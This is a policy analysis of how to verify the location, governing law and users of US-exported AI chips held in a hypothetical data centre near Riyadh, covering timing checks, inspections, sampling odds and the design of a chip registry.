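A device in Riyadh with a copied key could pass every location check while the real chip ran in Shanghai. But each chip has its own key, so someone hiding a 72-chip rack would have to copy 72 keys separately, unless they found a fault that affected the whole product line.

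Inspection and attestation therefore support each other. Checking the signature exposes a dummy with a genuine sticker, and a visit can expose a small computer answering in place of a missing chip. Frequent visits also shorten the time anyone has alone with the hardware.

If Greece won't allow many visits, monitoring the doors could be the next best option. Avellar and Grunewald describe a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. A similar system in the corridor outside the hub would be on ordinary Saudi ground and might not need Greece's consent. It could record every server-sized object that went in or out, but not what the technicians did to a chip inside. It would also show when Saudi officials had made an emergency entry, which would give both governments reason to check the chips again.

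### Would the host have any reason to interfere?

Saudi Arabia has reason not to seize a guest's hardware or turn away US inspectors, because it wants to attract foreign data centres and buy American chips. If it did either, other guests would leave and BIS could refuse the next licence. The chips would also lose value without spare parts, software updates and support from Nvidia.

This is a strong reply for an open seizure in normal times. As a made-up example, suppose a hub contains chips worth $1 billion to Saudi Arabia, which expects $10 billion of benefit from later deliveries. Seizing the chips would not be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of ending those deliveries, and the real chance would surely be much higher.

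The host would have much less to lose by keeping the hardware if later deliveries had already stopped, for example because the United States had cut off supplies or Saudi Arabia had broken relations with the guest country over a war. The Council of Ministers would also be most likely to end the arrangement in those circumstances.

Contracts deter delay less than they deter seizure. A ministry that took three weeks to approve an inspector's visit would rarely lose a contract over it, and three weeks is long enough to fill a warehouse with dummy chips. BIS's two 60-day periods would allow even more time.

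The incentive also belongs to the Saudi state as a whole, and not everyone who can reach the chips shares it. A night-shift technician, a landlord in debt or a broker with a buyer in Shenzhen may gain more from one stolen rack than from the country's AI strategy. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly used the large contract to carry out the diversion, and one of them was a co-founder of the supplier.

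The host's interest in future business is a good reason to expect that it would normally leave a hub near Riyadh alone. That interest doesn't justify omitting the inspection terms from the licence, since a host that means to cooperate gives up little by agreeing to them in advance.

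## How chips could move between legal zones without changing country

Under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, as Clyde & Co describes it, a hub can be just part of a data centre, so the border between two legal systems could be a wall or a locked cage. An inspector may therefore find that the rack they came to see is now in a different legal zone without having left the building.

A hypothetical data centre near Riyadh has two halls 80 metres apart, both run by the same Saudi company. The north hall is under Saudi law, while the south hall is an extended hub under German law. A rack in the north hall could come under German law if staff moved it to the south hall, or if the two governments extended the hub to cover the north hall. The company could also rent the rack's computing power to a different customer while the rack's location and the hall's legal status stayed the same.

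### Carrying, rezoning and reassigning

US rules treat these changes differently because an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use, not a change of place. Moving the rack to the south hall is not a transfer if the company keeps using it for the same work, but it is a transfer if a different firm runs that hall and takes over the rack.

BIS guidance describes a transfer as passing an item "from one person to another person". That wording would not cover a case where a company keeps its rack but puts it to a new use. The regulation covers that case, and it takes precedence over the guidance.

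BIS might never hear about a move within one company. Under BIS's published licensing rules, a buyer can change its address within the same country without getting a replacement licence or notifying BIS. Moving a rack 80 metres to another hall presumably requires neither. If BIS cares which hall the rack is in, it has to make that a condition of the licence.

The rules are stricter for companies with Data Center Validated End User status. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* bars them from transferring chips within a country, except to another location that BIS has authorised for the same company. But the rule refers to data centres, not parts of them. If BIS had authorised the whole building, the south hall would probably count as the same location.

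Rezoning is not by itself an in-country transfer. Suppose Saudi Arabia and Germany agree to add the north hall to the hub from 1 March. The same company would still be using the same chips for the same work. The licensing rules require a new application after a change in the ownership or legal status of a company named on the licence, but the hall is not a party to the licence. If the company set up a German subsidiary to run the enlarged hub, that might be an in-country transfer, because the end user might have changed.

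Rezoning can also affect just a few racks. For example, workers could move the cage that marks the hub's edge by five metres, leaving three racks on the other side. In a virtual hub, the law that governs a customer's content could change without any building work, such as when an Irish customer reincorporates in Japan.

Reassigning computing power takes a few commands. Most reassignments, such as reassigning a bank's chips to a retailer, need no US licence. But BIS (2025) stated that a change of user or use can count as an in-country transfer of chips a cloud provider already has. The statement concerned training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries when the provider knows the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November 2026 remote-access rule can require a licence for a large reassignment to such a company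 even when it serves neither purpose.

| Change | In-country transfer? | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staff carry the rack to another zone | Only if the end user or end use changes | Broken seals, lost connections, camera footage |
| The zone's legal status changes | No, unless the operator or the use changes too | An agreement or official notice, but usually nothing in the hall |
| The provider gives the computing power to another customer | Possibly, depending on the customer and the use | Entries in allocation and billing logs |

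Rezoning and reassigning leave no physical trace on the chip, so an inspector could photograph every rack before and after and find no difference.

### Why timing can't tell the halls apart

Carrying a rack changes its position by far too little for the timing checks that work between countries to detect. Moving it 80 metres farther from a landmark adds 160 metres to the round trip. Light covers 200 metres of fibre in a microsecond, so the reply arrives 0.8 microseconds later. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the added delay would be 0.53 microseconds.

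Even that assumes the halls are in line with the landmark. If the landmark is 10 km away at right angles to the line between the halls, its straight-line distances to the two halls differ by about 30 centimetres. Cables don't run in straight lines, and if both halls connect to a shared network room by cables of equal length, there may be no difference.

The best result that Alpay and Alpay obtained for a rented chip, 44 km, is 550 times the distance between the halls.

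Adding landmarks shrinks the region in which a chip could be, but only down to a limit set by the delays that all the replies share. Every reply has to pass through the same chip, server, network card and building cable. Let *s* be the shortest time that all this adds to any round trip, and *v* the signal speed the verifier assumes. Each landmark's circle then reaches at least this far beyond the chip in every direction:

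*v* × *s* / 2

If *s* is 10 microseconds, the extra distance is 1 km at fibre speed. Every circle therefore includes the other hall, and so does their overlap, however many landmarks the verifier uses. To exclude a hall 80 metres away, the verifier would need *s* below 0.8 microseconds, or below 0.53 using the stricter vacuum speed.

Keeping the fastest of many replies doesn't remove the fixed part of this delay. The verifier could subtract that part if it knew its length to within a fraction of a microsecond and the owner couldn't change it. But the owner could put a spare 80-metre coil of fibre in the line while the rack was in the north hall and take it out when the rack moved, so that the reply would take just as long as before.

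Identifying the chip by its physical fingerprint makes the timing less reliable. The method that Tee and Happel tested takes about 2.9 seconds per run. They warn that an owner might speed up the calculation, for example by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide a move. Finishing 1% sooner would save about 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 km away and back.

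A landmark in the same hall is more promising. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure processors that would sit alongside AI chips, notes that timing is usually very imprecise but could be very precise if a trusted landmark is close to the device. A landmark in the same hall removes internet delays from the measurement, leaving the time the chip takes to respond.

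Producing a digital signature takes far longer than a microsecond, so the chip couldn't sign each reply during the timed exchange. Distance-bounding protocols, which researchers developed for devices such as access cards, avoid this problem by exchanging single bits very quickly and authenticating the whole exchange afterwards. An AI chip would need special circuits to do the same. Timing also can't reveal whether someone moved the landmark to the other hall along with the rack, so ruling that out would require a seal or a camera.

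### Checks inside the building

Several cheaper checks can work over 80 metres. Each makes the verifier depend on somebody, often the company it is checking.

| Check | What it can detect | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Rack inventory | A chip missing from its listed rack | Whoever compiled the list and whoever compares it with the racks |
| Seals and cameras | Somebody opening a rack or carrying it out | Whoever installs them, holds the cameras' keys and reviews the footage |
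| Signed records from network switches | A server that disconnects or appears in another hall | The switch's maker and administrator, and whoever mapped the cables |
| Chips confirming their neighbours | A chip separated from its group | The chip maker, and whoever installed any fixed reference device |
| Tenancy logs | Computing power going to another customer | The provider, unless customers or meters confirm its figures |

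None of these would detect rezoning. To detect it, the verifier needs the bilateral agreement, the termination notice or the customer's contract, and has to trust the Saudi authorities and the provider to disclose changes promptly.

An inventory matches each serial number to a rack position. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit this inventory and a rack map before an inspection, and that auditors take photographs with the time and location embedded. The embedded location would be good evidence that the photographer was near Riyadh, but it would not reliably show which hall they were in.

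Video has a similar weakness because two halls can look identical. An auditor directing a video tour could have staff start outside the building and walk to the rack without interrupting the feed. If the feed instead cut to a camera already inside a hall, the auditor would have to rely on the sign on the door to identify the hall.

Seals and cameras can cover the time between inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and then installing cameras to make sure none leave. They point out that this could begin immediately, whereas remote checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

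A seal on a server's lid shows whether someone has opened the server, but staff could wheel the whole rack next door without breaking it. A seal that joins the rack to the floor would break if they did. Ordinary repairs would break seals too. One US supercomputing centre recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips would have about 45 replacements a year, or nearly one a week. Someone other than the operator would have to witness the repairs or inspect the new seals soon afterwards.

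Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that if someone tampers with one, another records it, and giving each a hardware certificate that identifies which camera produced the footage. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use would be ideal but aren't sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an off-the-shelf model that supports certificates, but couldn't confirm that it also embeds the time and location.

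The building's network equipment can supply another record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using data about network infrastructure to support timing results when a chip is close to a sensitive border. Here the border is a wall, and the relevant infrastructure is the switch that connects the hall's servers. If the switch signed an hourly record of which server was on which port, it would be easy to notice a server that disappeared from the north hall and appeared in the south hall an hour later.

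The company could evade this by running a long fibre from the south hall back to the server's old port, since data-centre links of several hundred metres are common. But a switch with precise hardware timestamps can measure the delay along a single cable to well under a microsecond, so it could detect an extra 80 metres. That measurement only reaches the server's network card, so attestation would still have to show that the right AI chip was connected to it. If the company under inspection administers the switch, it may also be able to alter what the switch reports, so the verifier would do better to install its own.

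In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a technology in which neighbouring systems regularly contact each other, so the others can detect when someone takes one away. He acknowledges that this shows that the systems are together but not where they are. He co-founded Caspia Technologies, the company behind the technology, and the article gives no test results.

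This would be useful against the theft of single chips, but the Riyadh company could defeat it by moving neighbouring chips together. Nvidia's 72-chip racks make that easy, because short copper cables already connect the chips as a group. If the company moved a rack across the corridor, each of the 72 chips would still detect its neighbours.

The group therefore needs a member that can't move, such as a small device sealed to the wall of the hall. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how the secure processor could measure its own distance from the landmark and report that it was in a permitted area without disclosing where. This might appeal to a foreign government with a private hub. The verifier would have to trust the processor's maker and the person who fixed the device to the wall.

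The useful evidence about reassignment is in the provider's logs. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips were doing and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified customers account for 6.6 million and idle time and repairs for 0.4 million, 200,000 remain unexplained. A prohibited customer renting 800 chips for all 30 days would need 576,000, so the unexplained hours couldn't include that rental.

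Verification is the weak point, because a dishonest provider could book a prohibited customer's hours under the retailer's name and the total would still balance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reconciling allocation logs with billing and usage records, which would expose careless fraud. Asking the retailer to confirm its bill would be a stronger check, because the provider would then need the retailer's cooperation to lie. A power meter can check only the total, since 800 chips use about as much electricity for one customer as for another doing similar work.

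### How many chips to check

An inspector can't test 10,000 chips in an afternoon, but a random sample is often enough to detect a large move. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *k* the number that have been moved and *n* the number of random checks. The chance of finding at least one moved chip is:

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

This is the formula for mail-in requests, with the missing fraction written as *k*/*N*. If 200 of 10,000 chips have been moved, each check has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that 100 checks all miss is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the inspector has about an 87% chance of finding at least one moved chip.

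| Chips moved, out of 10,000 | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 200 | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |

The formula assumes that the list is complete, nobody moves chips during the inspection, each draw is random and independent, and each check gives the right answer. It also assumes the inspector can draw the same chip twice. Ruling that out raises the result for 200 moved chips only from 86.7% to 86.9%.

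Sampling chips independently matters much more. Suppose the hall has 139 racks of 72 chips and the company has moved three whole racks, leaving convincing dummies in their place. An inspector who tests 144 chips drawn individually from the whole hall has about a 96% chance of detecting the move. If the inspector saves time by choosing two racks and testing all 144 chips in them, the chance falls to about 4%.

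Imperfect tests also reduce the odds of catching moved chips. If a dummy fools the inspector half the time, 100 checks have only about a 63% chance of finding any of the 200 moved chips. Tests can also flag correctly placed chips, which can waste an investigation. In Tee and Happel's test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single fingerprint run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, so roughly one correctly placed chip in a sample of 100 would look wrong. Taking the better match from two runs identified every chip and took about six seconds each.

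### Advance notice and false inventories

If the company knows that an inspector is coming on Thursday, it can bring all 200 chips back on Wednesday. *k* is then zero on the day of the visit, and no sample, however large, will reveal where the chips were on Tuesday.

An audit gives too much notice if the operator has time to move the chips back before it. The operator would have to fly servers back from Shanghai, but could return three racks from the next hall in a few hours. Rehman's objection to "periodic" audits is therefore much stronger for moves within one building.

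The company benefits even more if it learns which chips the inspector has chosen. A random sample of 100 would include only two of the 200 moved chips on average, so the company could bring back those two and leave the rest. The inspector should therefore draw the serial numbers after arriving. If a foreign government insists on two days' notice before anyone enters its hub, cameras on the doors can make up for much of the lost surprise, because they would record the racks coming back.

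A false inventory invalidates the calculation even when the visit is a surprise. If the company deletes the 200 moved chips from its list, the inspector samples only from the remaining 9,800, which are all where they should be. The company could also keep the chips on the list but change their recorded position to the south hall. The inspector would then find each chip in its listed position, and would notice the move only by comparing the list with the licence or with an earlier version of the list.

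The detection formula also fails when there are dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case. If inspectors only read the stickers, every check passes and the chance of detection is zero. Each sampled chip should therefore have to sign a fresh challenge while the inspector watches.

Financial auditors check inventories in both directions. They pick items from the list and look for them on the shelves, which reveals missing stock, and they pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list, which reveals unrecorded stock. In Riyadh, the second test would find the 200 deleted chips only if the inspector could also enter the south hall.

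The list should therefore start from records that the company can't edit, such as the manufacturer's serial numbers and shipping data. Later reports can update it, but validated data centres report their current inventory and customers to BIS only twice a year. If chips moved to the south hall in February and returned in May, neither report would have to show the move.

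## What a registry would have to record

A company that moved 200 chips to the south hall in February and brought them back in May could deny it unless someone else had kept a dated record of where each chip was. Governments and researchers already keep or plan several such records. An export official needs to know which chips are in a rack near Riyadh, where the rack is, whose law governs the hall and who uses the chips, but none of these records connects all four.

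### What existing and proposed records contain

| Record | Chip | Place | Governing law | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi register of hubs, under the draft law | Nothing | The hub | The foreign state and the agreement | Apparently no customers |
| US licence application | Model and quantity | Street addresses | Nothing | Buyer, recipient, end users and end use |
| US export filing | Class and quantity | Destination country | Nothing | End user |
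| Data Center Validated End User reports | Current inventory | The facility | Nothing | Customers, for some companies |
| Chip Security Act record, if Commerce keeps one | Each exported advanced chip | Its location | Nothing | End user |
| Registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose | Serial number | A registered location | Nothing | Owner |

Only the Saudi register would record governing law. According to O'Connell, a "Competent Authority" would maintain it. The Council of Ministers would choose that authority, and CMS names CST and the Saudi data and AI authority as candidates. An official with access to the register could learn that the south hall was under German law, but not which chips were in it.

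A US licence application has the opposite gap. A supplier that wants to send 1,000 B200s to Riyadh gives BIS the model number, quantity, price and combined processing performance, and attaches a purchase order. It must also give the name and street address of the buyer, any intermediary, the recipient and any other end user, and describe the end use in detail. BIS rejects vague answers such as "research". But the form has no box for serial numbers, so it can't show whether a particular chip is one of the 1,000. The street address also doesn't show which hall of a building the chips are in.

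Exporters file further details electronically when goods leave the United States. For shipments to approved data centres, the entries in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* include a licence code, the control-list class, the country and the mode of transport. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings but the public can't. If the servers for the Riyadh rack went directly from a factory in Taiwan to Saudi Arabia, there would normally be no US filing, and BIS would need the supplier's shipping records.

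Humain's unpublished conditions may require it to report more than this. BIS was still "engaging" with the company about them when Commerce approved the sale, according to Pietsch.

The Chip Security Act could fill part of the gap. Section 6(c) of the March 2026 text makes a record of chip locations and end users optional. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. The enforcement argument is strong, since nobody can draw a random sample of chips without a list. But even a compulsory record of locations and end users would not show a change in the law that governs the hall.

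Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the registry they propose for mail-in inspections could also require owners to register chips at specific locations, which would give a timing check a claimed location to test. Ideally, the registry would include chips shipped between foreign countries, but they doubt that every reseller and government would cooperate. If it covered only direct exports from the United States, it would not include the rack from Taiwan.

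### Whether the data-centre reports still apply

The reports from Data Center Validated End Users would be the most detailed existing US records, but BIS may not be receiving any. BIS created the programme in October 2024 to let approved data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised the programme, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, and in May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind that rule.

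Commerce had still not issued a replacement by 5 June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that Commerce's announcement was itself a rule. The policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule therefore can't formally take effect until Commerce submits it to Congress. The programme's guidelines were still in the regulations on 26 August, according to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

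The programme therefore remains in the regulations, but the list of approved companies in the May 2026 text contains only businesses in China and India under an older, general authorisation, and no data centres. An approved data centre can use its BIS letter before its name appears on the list, so the list doesn't prove that none has been approved. But it can't be assumed that a data hall near Riyadh is sending these reports.

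If a Saudi company joined, it would need a national authorisation, which covers one country. Every January and July, it would have to report its inventory, the date each item arrived and its current customers. A US cloud company could instead hold a universal authorisation and wouldn't have to list its customers in these reports, even for a data hall in Riyadh.

The guidelines also require an account of the chips at each facility every February and August. Read literally, that clause covers only countries on a BIS list of close allies, so it would leave out Saudi Arabia. This may be a drafting error, because the next clause, on total computing power, excludes only Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

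The original 2024 version, BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, required every approved data centre to list its customers and describe how each used the computing. If Commerce completes the rescission, it could restore those terms, and BIS would then learn more about end use than it does under the current terms.

### The fields a registry needs

Each field should help to catch something that could go wrong.

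| What goes wrong | Fields that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip arrives that no licence covers | Chip identity, licence and its conditions |
| Smugglers take a chip abroad | Host state, last verified location with radius and time |
| Staff carry a rack into another legal zone | Hall and rack |
| A hall comes under another state's law | Governing-law state and legal basis |
| The licensed company sells the chips or lets another firm run them | Owner, operator |
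| A Chinese group buys the operator | Ultimate parent |
| Chips leave and return between two reports | Date of every change |

The chip's identity should include both its serial number, for finding it in a rack, and its public key, for testing whether it is genuine.

The registry should record the hall and rack, which the operator declares or an inspector confirms, in a separate field from the verified location. An entry that read "north hall, rack 14, verified" would suggest that a measurement accurate only to within 300 km had identified a rack.

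A registry would have to record the agreement or approval that provides the legal basis, and what the foreign law covers. An entry of only "German law" doesn't show whether that law governs the data, the operator's services or the equipment.

A registry would have to record both the date each change happened and the date it learned of the change. Suppose a Chinese group buys the operator on 3 May, BIS approves another shipment on 1 June, and the operator reports the purchase on 20 June. If the registry recorded only the purchase date, BIS would appear to have known about the new parent when it approved the shipment. If it recorded only the reporting date, the operator would appear to have had no Chinese parent on 1 June.

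### A sample record before and after a change of zone

Here is an invented record for one B200 in the north hall, where Company A both owns and runs the chips. It assumes that Saudi Arabia has enacted the draft law and Saudi Arabia and Germany agree to add the north hall to the German extended hub from 1 March 2027.

| Field | Record on 1 December 2026 | Record on 5 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | B200, serial number 0417, public key on file | Same |
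| Hall and rack | North hall, rack 14 | Same |
| Host state | Saudi Arabia | Same |
| Governing-law state | Saudi Arabia | Germany for hosted data and probably the operator's services, Saudi Arabia for the rest |
| Legal basis | Ordinary Saudi law | Amended Saudi-German hub agreement |
| Owner | Company A | Same |
| Operator | Company A | Same |
| Ultimate parent | None above Company A, headquarters in Riyadh | Same |
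| Licence and conditions | Company A only, commercial cloud services, report any change of hall or governing law within seven days | Same |
| Last verified location | Within 300 km of the Riyadh landmark, 1 December 2026, 09:00 UTC | Within 300 km of the Riyadh landmark, 5 March 2027, 09:00 UTC |
| Latest change | Installed 10 November, reported 12 November | Zone changed 1 March, reported 4 March |

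The new timing result differs from the old one only in its date. The change of law isn't an in-country transfer, and Company A reported it within seven days. But a BIS inspector might now need Germany's consent to enter, so the official responsible for the licence has a reason to read the amended agreement.

If staff had instead carried the rack to the south hall, the hall and rack entry would have changed as well. In either case, the registry should add the new entry and keep the old one. A dispute over what happened in February would depend on Saudi law, even if the official looked up the chip in April.

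If each chip's record stated the governing law, rezoning a north hall with 10,000 chips would mean changing 10,000 records. A separate list of halls, with the governing law and legal basis of each, would be safer. Each chip's record would point to its hall, so one correction to the list would apply to every chip there. The list would need a dated floor plan, because Clyde & Co's description allows a hub to be only part of a data centre.

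### Why a virtual hub needs a tenancy record

Listing the law by hall doesn't work in a virtual hub, where it depends on the customer and several customers can share a chip. The registry therefore needs a separate tenancy record that lists, for each customer:

- the legal name, ultimate parent and state whose law governs its content
- the type and number of chips, or the share of a chip
- the start and end of the rental
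- whether the customer resells the computing.

Recording every chip reassignment centrally would be impractical. A provider that reassigned each of 10,000 chips five times a day would generate 50,000 entries daily. A central record would also reveal a lot about small customers that pose little export risk. The provider could instead keep the detailed logs itself and report only customers above a certain size.

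Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report each customer's total computing twice a year, measured as the number of operations the chips performed over the period. But the US remote-access threshold, just over 750 H100s, applies to the computing capacity a customer has at one time. A customer that rents 400 H100s for six months can use the same total as one that rents 800 for three, but only the second exceeds the threshold. The report should therefore also give the customer's peak capacity and the dates.

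A customer could also stay below the threshold at each of several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information to detect this, much as banks do to detect fraud. The providers would need to identify each customer's ultimate parent in the same way, since the customer might use a different subsidiary for each contract.

### What nuclear accounting does differently

Governments have long tracked nuclear material separately from the conditions that supplier states attach to it. Australia, for example, sells uranium for peaceful use only, and a buyer needs its consent to send the uranium to another country or reprocess the spent fuel. These conditions, called obligations, stay with the material abroad. If a US plant enriches Australian uranium for a Swedish reactor, the fuel in Sweden can carry obligations to both Australia and the United States.

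International inspectors verify how much material is at a site, whichever country supplied it. National authorities, and Euratom in the European Union, keep account of the obligations. A chip registry could separate location from legal obligations in the same way. It could record that the B200 near Riyadh is in Saudi Arabia, subject to a US licence and in a hall under German law, without having to choose one of those states as the chip's "real" location.

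The comparison fails because each chip has its own key, whereas uranium can't be tracked atom by atom. If a plant mixes 60 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium with 40 tonnes from elsewhere, nobody can separate them again, so the plant's accounts continue to treat 60 tonnes of the mixture as Australian-obligated. Some agreements let companies swap obligations between equivalent batches in different countries without shipping anything. A chip registry shouldn't allow such swaps, because exchanging the licence records of a B200 in Riyadh and another in Shanghai would hide a diversion.

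Nuclear accountants also have to tolerate small discrepancies. They calculate the material unaccounted for like this:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

At a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid, the result is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Chips, however, can be counted exactly. If a hall starts with 1,000 chips, receives 40 and sends away 12, it should have 1,028. A count of 1,026 means two chips are missing or somebody made a mistake.

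Nuclear inspectors can check use much more easily than chip inspectors could, because running a reactor changes its fuel in measurable ways, while a chip that has trained a prohibited model looks the same afterwards. Nuclear inspectors also have access rights under treaties, and no comparable treaty covers AI chips. A chip registry could therefore be more exact than a nuclear ledger about where each item should be, but much less reliable about how it had been used.

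### Who should keep the registry

| Keeper | Secrecy | Accuracy | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (BIS) | Already protects licence data, but foreign operators may not want to disclose their customers to it | Best on licences, weak on Saudi zones | Can fine companies and refuse licences, but needs consent to enter a hall |
| Saudi Arabia | Keeps the data in the country, but guest governments may not trust their host with it | Best on hubs and agreements, but lacks US licence data | Can order ordinary operators to correct entries, but may be unable to check inside an immune hub |
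| Guest country | Shares least with other governments | Knows its own hub in detail and little outside it | Can correct its own staff's entries, but nobody checks the government itself |
| Nvidia | Already receives data from many customers, who may object to sharing more | Best on chip identity, but depends on customers for the hall and doesn't cover other makers' chips | Can withhold support, but can't compel an answer |
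| Shared body | One leak could expose everyone's data | Can compare all the sources, but depends on what members send | Has only the powers its members give it |

BIS has the best claim to keep the main chip list, because it decides which chips each company may have and can refuse the next licence if a company won't correct an error. But if BIS kept the registry, a foreign government would know where a guest country's servers were. BIS already allows some secrecy, since an approved data-centre company can ask for the public list to show its corporate address instead of the data centre's.

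Saudi Arabia should remain the source for the hub's legal status, because BIS would only copy it from Saudi documents. Saudi Arabia has less reason to look for diversion, because its companies could lose future deliveries if any were found. A guest country that reported on its own private hub would have a similar conflict of interest.

Nvidia knows which serial number and key belong to each chip it makes, so anyone else who kept the registry would need Nvidia's help at the start. But Nvidia may be slow to accuse a large buyer, because it makes money by selling chips.

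A shared body would be fairest to all three governments, but they would first have to negotiate its powers. Splitting the work would probably be faster. BIS would record chips and licences, Saudi Arabia would record halls and governing law, and the provider would keep tenancy records for auditors to inspect. The three could link their records if they used the same ID number for each hall and customer.

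The keepers could also guard against backdating without showing one another all their records. Each would send the others a daily hash, a short code calculated from its records and a secret random number. The hash doesn't reveal the records, but if somebody later altered an entry, the records would no longer match that day's hash. The hashes wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start.

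### When two registers disagree

On 2 March, the Saudi register might list the north hall under German law while BIS still listed it under Saudi law. If Company A reported the change on 4 March, the entries differed only because of the reporting delay. BIS should correct its entry, and the two dates would show that nobody had hidden the change.

The keepers should agree in advance which evidence settles each field. The signed agreement should determine the governing law, and the BIS licence should determine who may have the chip. A fast signed reply from the chip should outweigh a company's declaration about which country the chip is in, but an inspector's visit is better evidence of which rack holds it. If one register prevailed on every field, BIS would rule on Saudi hub agreements, or Saudi Arabia would rule on US licences.

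Counts can differ for ordinary reasons too. If BIS licensed 1,000 chips and the operator lists 995, smugglers may have taken five. But an operator with that many chips might replace four or five faulty ones in a normal year, so the official should check the repair records before accusing anyone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest software that compares customer reports with licences and shipping records, then flags mismatches for a person to review.

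A serial number listed in two places is a more serious problem. If one register lists chip 0417 in Riyadh and another lists it in Kuala Lumpur, a verifier should send both machines a new challenge at the same moment. If only one returns a valid signature, the other entry may come from a copied sticker or a typing error. If both return valid signatures within 2 ms to landmarks in their own cities, somebody has probably copied the key, and neither reply reliably shows where the real chip is.

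While a dispute lasts, the registry should keep both entries, mark the field as disputed and set a deadline for evidence. A licence could bar the company from moving or selling the affected chips until then. Otherwise, the company could benefit from leaving the dispute unresolved.

Evidence about the chips may not settle a dispute between governments. Suppose Saudi Arabia records that it ended the German hub agreement on 1 January, while Germany says the termination was invalid. Neither state's register binds the other, and BIS has no authority to decide between them. The BIS record should show both positions, and an inspector who wants to enter the hall should ask both governments for consent.
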